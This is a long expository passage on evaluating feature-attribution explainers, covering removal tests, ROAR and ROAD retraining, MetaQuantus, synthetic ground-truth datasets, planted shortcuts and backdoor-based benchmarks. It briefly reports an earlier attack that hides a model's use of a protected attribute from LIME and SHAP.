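A third possibility, as with the alarm, is that neither the network nor LIME is at fault. The head might be enough for the network to recognise a bird, and so might the body. The network could then reasonably keep its prediction when the body is removed, and LIME could reasonably give the body a high score. We could test this by removing the head alone and then the head and body together. If the output falls sharply only when both are gone, they were probably substitutes. We should check the probability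 as well as the predicted label, since the probability can fall a long way before the label changes.

### Removal tests are explainers too

When we remove a single feature, the drop in the output is an attribution score called leave-one-out, so an explainer that returns these scores will agree perfectly with the test. Ju and colleagues suspected that this gives some explainers an unfair advantage, and compared three explainers on a film review sentiment model that was 86.4% accurate.

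Their leave-one-out explainer deletes a word and records how the prediction changes. Marg instead averages over other words that could stand in the same place, weighted by how likely a language model makes them. HEDGE repeatedly splits the sentence into smaller pieces and scores a piece by overwriting all the other words with padding, a meaningless filler. Each explainer came first in the test that most resembled it:

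| Removal test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete high-scoring words (AOPC, higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace high-scoring words with likely alternatives (area under the curve, lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pad low-scoring words (AOPC, higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

The HEDGE paper had used the deletion test, and the Marg paper had used the replacement test. Ju and colleagues then swapped the two ways of altering the text. With AOPC and replacement, Marg beat leave-one-out, 0.391 to 0.378. With the area under the curve and deletion, where lower is better, leave-one-out beat Marg, 0.526 to 0.588. So the winner depended on how they altered the words, not on the formula for summarising the results.

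HEDGE's case is less clear. It came last in all four tests that altered the high-scoring words, and came first only when Ju and colleagues kept those words and padded the others. That last test is closer to a test of sufficiency, and as the alarm and the keys show, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give different results for good reasons. HEDGE may be better at finding words that are sufficient for the prediction than words that are necessary for it.

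Rawal and colleagues give a general derivation. Many tests treat an attribution $I$ as a forecast of how the output changes when we move from $x$ to a nearby input $n$. The forecast is $f(x) + I \cdot (n - x)$, and the test adds up its errors over a set $\mathcal{N}_x$ of artificial inputs:

$$\ell(I) = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\bigl( f(n), \; f(x) + I \cdot (n - x) \bigr)$$

Here $F$ measures the size of an error, for instance as its square. If an explainer returns the $I$ that minimises this sum, no other explainer can beat it, by definition. With squared errors and random noise around $x$, this explainer is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the plain gradient. If the artificial inputs instead combine the patient's values with average values, and are weighted appropriately, it is SHAP.

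Suppose we test attributions for the alarm at $(1, 1)$ on two artificial inputs, with a different detector off in each. Neither input changes the output, so the best attribution is $(0, 0)$. If we add the input with both detectors off and weight all three equally, the best attribution becomes $(1/3, 1/3)$. If we instead use SHAP's weights, which force the scores to add up to the whole change in output, it becomes $(1/2, 1/2)$.

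AOPC doesn't quite fit this formula because it ignores the size of the scores. But an explainer could try every order of the features and return the one with the highest AOPC, so the same argument applies.

Even a perfect measure of correctness would have an optimal explainer, namely one that always gave the correct attribution, so having one is not in itself a fault in a test. The problem is that each choice of artificial inputs has a different optimal explainer, and choosing between the inputs means choosing a definition of importance, which cannot be determined from the model. A test can still be right for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know which words would change the prediction if a moderator deleted them should use the deletion test, and can reasonably prefer the explainer that does best on it, but that does not make the explainer correct in any wider sense. Sarpong and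 Commey mention an especially clear example, a test of whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which integrated gradients passes automatically.

### Artificial inputs

Replacing features also tends to create off-distribution inputs. A photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the network handles such pictures badly, even if the hidden part played no role in the original prediction. The output can also stay high for reasons unrelated to whether the hidden part mattered. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) points out that many classifiers have a catch-all class for inputs that fit nowhere else. If an image is already in that class, damaging it will usually leave it there, so no part of the image will seem to matter.

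Making only small changes might avoid unnatural inputs, but then the test may not detect anything. Rawal and colleagues built an example from four clusters of data, centred on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$. The model predicts 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $x_1$ is the important feature. At the point $(2, 2)$, PGI adds noise to one feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, $x_1$ almost never crosses zero, and PGI is practically 0 for both features. With a standard deviation of 2, $x_1$ crosses zero about 16% of the time and PGI is higher for $x_1$, but many of the altered points then lie between or beyond the clusters, where there is no real data. To choose the right amount of noise, we would already have to know the right attribution.

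Someone can also exploit artificial inputs deliberately. Rawal and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on LIME and SHAP that uses models for lending and criminal justice. The models decide by a protected attribute (sex or race) on real inputs but by harmless features on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation shows the protected attribute as unimportant. In ten such cases, they compared an attribution that named the protected attribute with ones that named a harmless decoy. PGI failed to rank the correct attribution above the decoys in three cases, and PGU failed in seven.

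These failures are worrying because an auditor might use a removal test to catch this kind of deception. The tests measured how the models respond to altered inputs, as intended, but a loan applicant wants to know how the model treated a real application. Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that uses only real inputs.

### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to get around the problem of off-distribution inputs. They compute attributions for all the images in the dataset, replace the highest-scoring pixels in each one, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that images with replaced pixels are no longer off-distribution. If the new network's accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the explainer must have found pixels that carried important information.

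But the test now measures the accuracy of a different model. Akhavan Rahnama asks what we could conclude if the new network did not represent the original one. Suppose a model uses only the first of the two database columns that store the same measurement. An attribution that gives the first column all the credit correctly describes this model. If we overwrite that column and retrain, the new model will learn to use the second and be just as accurate, so the attribution will fail the test. ROAR therefore measures whether information is still available in the data, which is useful for choosing what to measure in future patients but can differ from what the original model used. Tomsett and colleagues add that ROAR can only grade an explainer as a whole, not a single attribution, and that the repeated training takes a lot of computation.

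Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer highlights the object, so the test greys out pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can tell the class from the position of the grey pixels, so its accuracy stays high and the good explainer scores badly.

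To describe this leak, they used mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much we learn about $B$ by observing $A$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the replaced pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information about the class in the remaining pixels, but the left side also includes $I(C; M)$, the information about the class in the mask itself. If the network can see exactly which pixels were replaced, the last term is zero and does not offset $I(C; M)$.

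The leak was large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show only the shape of the removed area. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours are weighted 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. The result looks like a blurred patch, and it is much harder to tell which pixels are original.

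Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers in several ways and calculated the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | Fixed replacement value | ROAD's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first and lowest scores first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest scores first and lowest scores first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
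| With and without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so they recommend leaving it out. The test then uses the original model again, which answers Akhavan Rahnama's objection. Without retraining, the test took 33 seconds per explainer instead of 3,903.

This is an improvement, and anyone who runs a removal test on images should at least avoid using plain grey pixels as the replacement. But the agreement doesn't show that the rankings are correct. Blurring can also hide the importance of a feature. Suppose a network recognises ships partly by the blue water around them. If we replace some of the water with an average of the neighbouring pixels, the replacement will be blue too, so the output won't change and the water will seem unimportant. A fixed replacement value removes the colour but creates an unnatural picture. Choosing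 between the two is much like choosing between interventional and observational Shapley values.

A developer could instead train the model to handle missing features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a given family of changes to the input and the model's training included such changes. If a network was trained on texts with missing words, we can remove words without giving it unfamiliar input, and we are still testing the model that people will use. But this doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained without such texts. It also doesn't solve the alarm problem, because a model trained with missing features can still have two features that replace each other.

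### Removing words from a language model's input

Researchers now use removal tests on large language models, again with different rules for replacing the removed text. *DMDIntel* (2026) overwrites the highest-scoring words or word fragments with blank space. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the marker that normally signals the end of a text. Each paper reports good results for the new explainer it introduces. *DMDIntel* always came first or second, and the attribution graphs improved on five existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two datasets with the models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

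Forty wins out of forty is impressive, but all the comparisons use the same replacement, an end-of-text marker. That marker is a very strange input in the middle of a question, and if it distorts the results, it probably does so in all forty. Ju and colleagues easily changed the winner on film reviews, so repeating the comparisons with deleted sentences and with plausible substitutes would be a more convincing test.

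*DMDIntel* also reports that integrated gradients did well on a hate-speech dataset by picking out a few explicit words, though it missed other words that matter in context. An explainer can evidently do well in a removal test by finding a few decisive words, even if it scores the other words poorly.

Some newer tests don't fix the number of words to remove. They keep each word with probability equal to its score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, blank out the rest, and measure how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours explainers that give higher scores overall, because more of the text is kept. If an explainer gives every word 0.9, the test keeps about 90% of the text, so the output hardly changes and the explainer does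 well on sufficiency. An explainer that gives every word 0.1 does badly, even though the two attributions are equally uninformative.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of an explainer's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to keep, which is the same for every explainer. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of about 0.34, and leaves their order unchanged. Repeating the test for many values of $\pi$ shows whether a few words are enough to preserve the output or whether the evidence is spread over the text.

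They tried this on Llama and Mistral models and included a new explainer they had developed. The new explainer did well when they removed high-scoring words, but no explainer was consistently best when they kept those words instead. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the altered texts are no more natural, because each word is still either present or replaced by a row of zeros, and the models rarely if ever received such gaps in training.

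When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the result of a removal test can depend on whether that reasoning is kept or rewritten. Suppose a prompt gives a patient's glucose reading, and the model repeats the reading in its reasoning before predicting diabetes. If we delete the reading from the prompt but keep the reasoning, the prediction may not change, because the reasoning still contains a copy of the number. If we instead have the model write its reasoning again without the reading, the prediction may well change.

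*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore says that people should specify what an attribution is meant to explain, which features can receive scores, and what stays fixed. A removal test must then change those features and remeasure the quantity being explained. In the example, the attribution could explain either the final word given the existing reasoning or the answer the model would give if it started over, and a test of one can't check an attribution for the other.

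### Testing the tests

If removal tests disagree, we need a way to judge them. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues reasoned that they could not check validity without the true attributions, but they could check reliability, which a measure must have to be valid.

The study tested four explainers, and an edge detector for comparison, on a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 86% accuracy. When the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring, SHAP and gradient-times-input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) did best. When they started with the lowest-scoring pixels, the edge detector was now among the best, SHAP came third and gradient-times-input came last.

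The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and changing those to the average colour removes little that the network needs. Its good result came from the pictures and the replacement colour, not from any information about the network. An edge detector is therefore a useful control, because if it beats real explainers in a removal test, something is wrong with the test.

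The order in which features are removed can still change which explainer scores better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets an image's 196 patches to zero one at a time, in both highest-first and lowest-first order, and subtracts the area under the highest-first curve from the area under the lowest-first curve. On the ImageNet photographs, its new explainer, BiCAM, beat an older one, AGCAM, by 0.382 to 0.369. On the highest-first area alone, where lower is better, AGCAM would have won with 0.161 to BiCAM's 0.165.

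Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether the explainers ranked in the same order on every photograph. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was never above 0.48, and researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. So even if an explainer is best on average, a removal test gives little assurance that it will be best for the next picture.

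I am less sure that this disagreement is a fault in the tests. One explainer may really be better for photographs of frogs and another for photographs of ships, and a valid test would then rank them differently for the two subjects. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts the same kind of check, partly because a consistent ranking makes it easier to choose an explainer for future use, but consistency isn't evidence that the ranking is right. The reversal between the two orders is more troubling because the photographs, the network and the attributions were the same. Tomsett and colleagues say that their results come from one network and show only that such tests can be unreliable.

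*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach into a system called MetaQuantus. The system makes tiny changes to the input or the network's weights, which should barely affect a test's results, and then drastic changes, which should make the results clearly worse. It combines four measures of whether this happens into an overall score between 0 and 1. Of ten tests tried on ImageNet, the best and worst were both removal tests. Pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, scored best, at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of groups of pixels with the drops in the network's output when they are removed, scored worst, at 0.480.

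A good score in MetaQuantus doesn't mean a test measures correctness. Sparseness, which only measures how much an attribution concentrates on a few pixels, scored 0.636. The requirement about drastic changes is also questionable. Hedström and colleagues scramble a network's weights and then compute new attributions for the scrambled network. A perfect explainer would describe that network as accurately as the original, so a valid test should give it the top score both times, but MetaQuantus would lower the test's own score for doing so.

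Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead looked for a model whose true attributions they could write down. They trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, and treated the pixels that a tree examined to make a prediction as the important ones. They set the size of each score using the impurity criterion, which measures how well a question separates the training data. They then scored these supposedly perfect attributions with four existing measures, first for shapes on a black background and then for shapes on textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels creates more unnatural images.

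| Measure | Black background | Textured background | Value they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 | 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 | 0.487 | 1 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 0.219 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | about 86 million | 0 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use. Their results for region perturbation don't support this, because its score, AOPC, has no fixed value for a perfect attribution. For the alarm with two detectors and a casing, even the best possible order of removing features scores only 0.5. Region perturbation also did slightly better on the textured backgrounds, although they write that all four measures did worse.

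The attributions were probably not perfect either. If a tree splits first on whether a patient is over 50 and then applies the same glucose test on both branches, this method would give age a positive score, even though age makes no difference to the prediction. A removal test would correctly show that changing the age has no effect, but would score lower for disagreeing with the "true" attribution. Using impurity is also a problem because it measures how useful a split was across the training data, not how much it changed one prediction. A correlation of 0.787 could therefore reflect a fault in either the removal test or the attributions.

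The fall from 0.787 to 0.298 is harder to dismiss, and it fits the idea that unnatural inputs make removal tests worse. But the backgrounds also differ in how often blacking out a pixel changes the image. Most pixels on a black background are already black, so removing them changes nothing, while on a textured background nearly every removal changes the image and can send it down a different branch of the tree.

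## Can a known answer be built into the training data?

Researchers can also get a known answer by creating the training data themselves. They write a rule that turns features into labels, use it to generate thousands of examples, and train a model on them. If the rule uses only glucose and BMI, a good attribution should give those two features high scores and all the others scores near zero. The model can be any black box, and the check doesn't require artificial inputs with features missing.

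### Random rules

Seneca-RC, which Riccardo Guidotti published in 2021, makes up a new rule for each dataset. teex, an open-source Python library, includes a version for feature attributions with these steps:

1. Build a formula $g$ from random terms, one for each feature. A term can be a function of that feature alone, such as its square or sine, or combine it with a second feature, for example by multiplying them. Add up the terms.
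2. Draw values for the features from a normal distribution, and give an input the label 1 if $g(x) > 0$ and 0 otherwise.
3. To find the true scores for an input $x$, look up the nearest generated input with the opposite label. Then look up the input $t$ that is nearest to that one and has the same label as $x$. This $t$ lies close to the boundary between the two labels.
4. Calculate the derivative of $g$ with respect to each feature at $t$, and rescale the results.

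Suppose $g = x_1^2 - x_2$ and the input is $(3, 0)$, which has the label 1 because $g = 9$. The nearest point on the boundary is $(1, 1)$, where the derivatives are $(2, -1)$. With plenty of data, these are roughly the true scores before rescaling. But the derivatives at the input are $(6, -1)$, so an explainer that computed the gradient there exactly would not match the true scores. The Shapley values with a baseline of zeros are $(9, 0)$. Seneca-RC uses one of several definitions of importance, and explainers that use another receive lower marks.

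The rescaling in teex can also give a feature's score the wrong sign. For each feature, it turns the lowest derivative in the dataset into −1 and the highest into 1. If a feature's derivatives run from 1 to 3, raising that feature always raises $g$, yet its "true" score is −1 for some inputs.

According to teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, Guidotti originally conceived the method to generate transparent classifiers, not training data. With a transparent classifier, the formula is itself the model being explained, but a separate network trained on the generated data can differ from that formula.

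### Orange Skin and the switch

*Learning to Explain* (2018) tested explainers on four datasets whose rules are fixed. In the one called Orange Skin, each input has ten features drawn from a normal distribution, and only the first four affect the label. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which reuses the data, gives the rule as

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2 - 4)}$$

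Inputs near the centre mostly have label 1 and those far from it mostly have label 0, so class 0 surrounds class 1.

The answer key lists the first four features as important for every input, which is doubtful for some of them. The log-odds of label 1 (the logarithm of its odds) equal 4 minus the sum of these features' squares, so they form an additive model. If the first feature is 2 and the next three are 0, then with a baseline of zeros the first accounts for the whole change of −4, and the other three get 0, as the noise features do. If we instead compare with the average over the data, where each square averages 1, the four scores are $(-3, 1, 1, 1)$. Both attributions are correct, but only the second matches the key.

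The switch dataset is closer to a local answer, because the important features change from input to input. The first feature comes from one of two normal distributions, centred on 3 and −3. If it comes from the one at 3, features 2 to 5 determine the label by the Orange Skin rule. Otherwise features 6 to 9 determine it, with the exponent

$$-100 \sin(2x_6) + 2|x_7| + x_8 + e^{-x_9}$$

in place of the one above. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two distributions meet around zero, so that features 2 to 9 could all count as important. This affects very few inputs, since a value from either distribution ends up on the wrong side of zero only about once in 740 times.

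The second formula has a more serious defect. Its sine term runs from −100 to 100, while the other three terms together usually come to less than 10. A model that used only $x_6$ could therefore agree with the full formula on about 99% of the inputs it applies to. An attribution that correctly showed that this model does not use $x_7$, $x_8$ and $x_9$ would then score poorly.

### A model that has not learned the rule

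The main weakness of synthetic data is that high accuracy doesn't prove the model learned the rule used to generate the data. The answer key describes that rule, but the attribution is supposed to describe the model. If they disagree, we can't tell whether the attribution is wrong or the model learned a different rule.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tried to solve this by changing how the data is generated. They point out that if the label depends on features A and B, but C and D correlate with them, a model can use C and D and still be very accurate. Their generator avoids such correlations by producing well-separated clusters and making the features independent within each one. Each cluster $k$ has a random mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones, which determines the features that affect the label there, and random weights $w_k$, which determine how strongly. The label depends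 on the product of the weights, the mask and the feature values, and the mask serves as the correct answer for every input in the cluster. The standard dataset has 5,000 inputs with 20 features.

Agarwal and colleagues state that any accurate model trained on such data will follow these answers. That can only be true for changes that keep an input in its own cluster. Suppose there are two clusters, centred on $(-5, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, and the mask for both allows only $x_2$ to matter. In the left cluster the label is 1 when $x_2$ is positive, and in the right cluster it is 1 when $x_2$ is negative. An accurate model has to use $x_1$ to distinguish the clusters. If we change $x_1$ from −5 to 5 and leave $x_2$ alone, the prediction flips, even though the mask gives $x_1$ a zero. SHAP, which replaces features with values from other inputs, would often make this change and give $x_1$ some credit.

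Akhavan Rahnama shows a similar conflict in a small network trained on four clusters. In one cluster, the mask excluded the feature on the horizontal axis, although the network used that feature to separate the classes at the nearest part of its decision boundary.

DFKI, a German AI research centre that maintains a catalogue of evaluation methods, accepts answers derived from a dataset as a test of fidelity only if the process that produced the data uniquely determines the reasons for each label. One way to get closer to this is to train a model on every possible input, as *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) does with logic gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A model that is right on every combination must compute the same function as the gate, at least for those inputs. The expected answer depends on the gate's output. When AND outputs 1, every input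 matters, but when it outputs 0, a single zero is enough and any other zeros are redundant.

Even here, the answer depends on the explainer. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros depend only on the outputs for these combinations, so they are the same for the gate and the model. The gradient can be almost anything, because it depends on how the network behaves between 0 and 1, where there was no training data.

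Akhavan Rahnama also criticizes several of these datasets for giving every input the same true scores. The key for Orange Skin never changes, and the key for the Gaussian clusters changes only from one cluster to the next. Seneca-RC has the same problem when its rule is linear. For the rule $2x_1 - x_2$, Akhavan Rahnama reports true scores of $(1, -1)$ for each of 1,000 inputs. (The derivatives are $(2, -1)$, so the key also fails to show that the first feature counts twice as much.) An explainer that returned the same list for every input could get full marks on such data, even though it would be giving a global explanation.

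### A feature that only cancels noise

A feature can be important to a perfect model even if it has no connection with the label. Suppose a laboratory instrument adds the same random error to every glucose reading in a batch. Let $x_1$ be the reading for a patient's sample and $x_2$ the reading for a blank sample with no glucose. Then $x_1$ is the patient's true glucose plus the error, and $x_2$ is the error alone. If the true glucose is 154 and the error is 6, the readings are 160 and 6. The best model for predicting the true glucose is $x_1 - x_2$, which returns exactly 154.

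Nobody could predict a patient's glucose from the blank sample alone. But if glucose and the error vary equally, $x_1$ alone explains only half of the variation in glucose, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ together explain all of it. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor because it helps suppress the noise in another variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have studied the problems such variables cause for explainers.

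An answer key that lists the features related to the label would assign zero to $x_2$, but a faithful attribution cannot. If the average glucose level is 120 and the average error is 0, the interventional Shapley values are 40 for $x_1$ and −6 for $x_2$. The −6 is correct because the model subtracts 6 from the reading.

Observational Shapley values, which follow relationships in the data, give the blank sample 7 and $x_1$ 27 if glucose and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. If we know only that the patient's reading is 40 above average, we should expect glucose to be 20 above average, because half of the variation in readings is error. Learning that the error was only 6 raises this estimate to 34. The blank sample doesn't change the estimate if we learn it first and adds 14 if we learn it second, so its average contribution is 7. Both kinds of score therefore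 give the suppressor credit, though with opposite signs.

A doctor looking for signs of diabetes can ignore the blank sample, but an explanation of how the model arrived at 154 has to include it. A benchmark that penalises all credit for features unrelated to the label will therefore penalise some accurate explainers. Designers can avoid this by making the noise features independent of the informative ones, as in Orange Skin, but measurements in real datasets are often related like the two in this example.

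### Planting a feature in real data

Researchers can add one feature to a real dataset, instead of inventing a whole dataset, and make that feature determine the label. Ribeiro and colleagues did something like this when they chose training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. The snow was a shortcut, an easy feature that a model can use instead of the one people intended.

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, planted shortcuts in reviews of films, phones and books. They picked two words at random and gave the same label to every training review that contained both. They then trained a model on the altered labels and checked its predictions on new reviews with those words. If it agreed with the planted rule on less than 90% of them, they started again with another pair. The average agreement was 95%. Finally, they took test reviews whose labels the rule had changed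 and counted how many of the two words appeared among each explainer's top features.

A greedy explainer, which removes the words that change the output most, usually beat LIME and SHAP on the black-box models but did worse on decision trees. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the greedy method ignores interactions, and their rule depends on an interaction between two words. But when a rule requires both words, removing either one can change the prediction, which makes them easy for the greedy method to find. A rule that applied when either word was present would be harder, because removing one word would leave the other to trigger the rule, as with the two smoke detectors.

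The 90% check shows that the model's predictions match the rule, but not that the model uses the planted words. If a third word nearly always accompanies one of them, the model could use the third word instead. Sippy and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with many random word pairs, so that bad luck affects all explainers equally. This is only partly convincing, because repetition would not remove the advantage of an explainer that listed both a planted word and its companion. That explainer would find the planted word every time, while an accurate explainer that listed only the word the model used would sometimes miss it.

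We get better evidence by adding the planted feature to an input, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the prediction changes. This is easy with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a pattern called a trigger, such as a watermark, to some training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a target class. The trained network classified ordinary pictures normally, but when the trigger was present it chose the target class in up to 100% of cases.

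To test an explainer, Yang and colleagues take a picture with the trigger and restore the pixels that the explainer scores highest to their original values. If the explainer has found the trigger, the prediction should return to the true class. They also measure how much of the trigger lies among the chosen pixels. Because they have the same picture without the trigger, they can use its pixels instead of painting the chosen ones grey. They acknowledge that partly restored pictures can still be slightly unlike the training data.

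Label reassignment, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2022, can rule out other explanations for a model's success. Suppose we assign pictures to two equally large classes at random, then put a watermark on 95% of the pictures in one class and 5% of those in the other. Nothing else in a new picture helps predict its class, so without the watermark a model would be right half the time. If the model reaches 95% accuracy on new pictures, it must follow the watermark almost always. If it reaches 86%, its predictions must match the watermark on 90% of the pictures. However, the model now performs a meaningless task, and an explainer that does well on this model might do worse on one that recognises real objects.

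These tests can establish that a feature matters, but not what its score should be. Suppose a planted stamp and a shadow in the lung both raise a model's predicted probability of pneumonia. The model outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with the shadow alone, 0.9 with the stamp alone, and 0.9 with both. Removing the stamp when the shadow is present lowers the output by 0.3, while adding it when the shadow is absent raises the output by 0.8. The stamp's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.55. The stamp matters by all three measures, so an attribution that gives it zero is wrong, but planting the stamp doesn't establish which of the three numbers an attribution should give.

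With a backdoor, we can measure the trigger's total effect by comparing the model's output on the picture with its output on the clean version. If we accept the clean version as the baseline, the scores of the trigger's pixels should add up to that effect, but we still don't know how to divide it among them. Sippy and colleagues check only whether the planted words are among the top features, because their rule gives an unordered set of words.

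### Two benchmarks from 2026

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that takes its true scores from drops in the trained model's output. It builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds by Hesse and colleagues, in which the combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail, determines the class. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so a picture without a beak is similar to those the network was trained on.

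Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and turned the silhouettes' outlines into time series. For tabular data, they generated about four million inputs with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. An input has the label 1 if

$$0.5 \sin\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\bigr) + 0.25 \sin\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\bigr) + 0.125 \sin\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\bigr) > 0.6$$

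The true score of a feature is the drop in the network's output when that feature goes down by one step. This works even if the network hasn't learned the rule. The time series classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63, compared with 0.98 for the tables.

They compared attributions with the true scores using a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match. For silhouettes and time series, they also calculated an AUC, which measures how well an attribution separates important places from randomly chosen ones. A random attribution has an AUC of 0.5.

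| Explainer | Tables, similarity | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | 0.500 | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 | 0.510 | |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 | 0.555 | |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 |
| RISE | | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 |

DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and RISE averages the model's output over many randomly masked copies of the input.

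The gradient's near-perfect result on the tables is expected, because the change in output over a step of 0.01 is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. The other explainers were measuring something different. Take the input $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$. Compared with an input of zeros, the first feature adds 0.5 to the sum in the rule, the second 0.18 and the third 0.09. But the sine curve is flat at 1, so lowering the first feature by one step barely changes the sum. If the network's output depends only on the sum, the first feature gets only about 1.5% of the total importance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would correctly rank the first feature highest, and would score badly as a result. The method of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in effect uses a baseline one step below the input, though they consider it an advantage that the method needs no external baseline.

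LIME had the lowest similarity and the highest AUC on the silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP score whole segments, which helps them separate the bird from the background but not identify the right part of the bird. The key also gives every pixel in a part the same score. If the network detected a beak by its tip, an attribution that highlighted only the tip would score lower because it was more precise than the key. They conclude that no explainer was consistently accurate across the three kinds of data. This is true of agreement with their key, but much of the disagreement on the tabular data comes from the choice of definition.

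*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) took the true scores from the rule instead. Its benchmark has three kinds of synthetic table, each with 5,000 inputs, 20 features and three classes. Only the first five or six features affect the class. In the linear table, each class has a score that is a weighted sum of five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The sparse table uses scores such as $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, and the interaction table uses scores such as $x_0 x_1 + x_2$. A feature's true score is the derivative of the class's score with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, with the sign dropped.

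Katakam also introduced a new explainer, AGOP-IxG. It calculates the network's gradients $g_i$ for all $n$ training inputs and combines them in a matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

It then removes the weakest directions from $M$ and multiplies the gradient for a new input by the result. This strengthens the directions in which the network's output varies most across the training data. The table shows the average rank correlation with the true scores and, in brackets, the share of the total score assigned to noise features. Katakam averaged the results over four runs, each with new data and a new network.

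| Explainer | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (7%) | 0.516 (24%) | 0.534 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (16%) | 0.511 (41%) | 0.466 (50%) |
| LIME | 0.696 (17%) | 0.358 (62%) | 0.230 (63%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 (25%) | 0.403 (45%) | 0.432 (53%) |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.521 (30%) | 0.400 (46%) | 0.431 (54%) |

AGOP-IxG was best on both measures for all three tables, and it took a tenth of a second or less, while SHAP took 33 seconds. But the last row casts doubt on what the benchmark measures. The answer key was computed by applying a formula to the rule, and gradient-times-input applies the same formula exactly to the network. Its disagreement with the key must therefore come from differences between the network's scores and the rule's, not from an error in the explainer.

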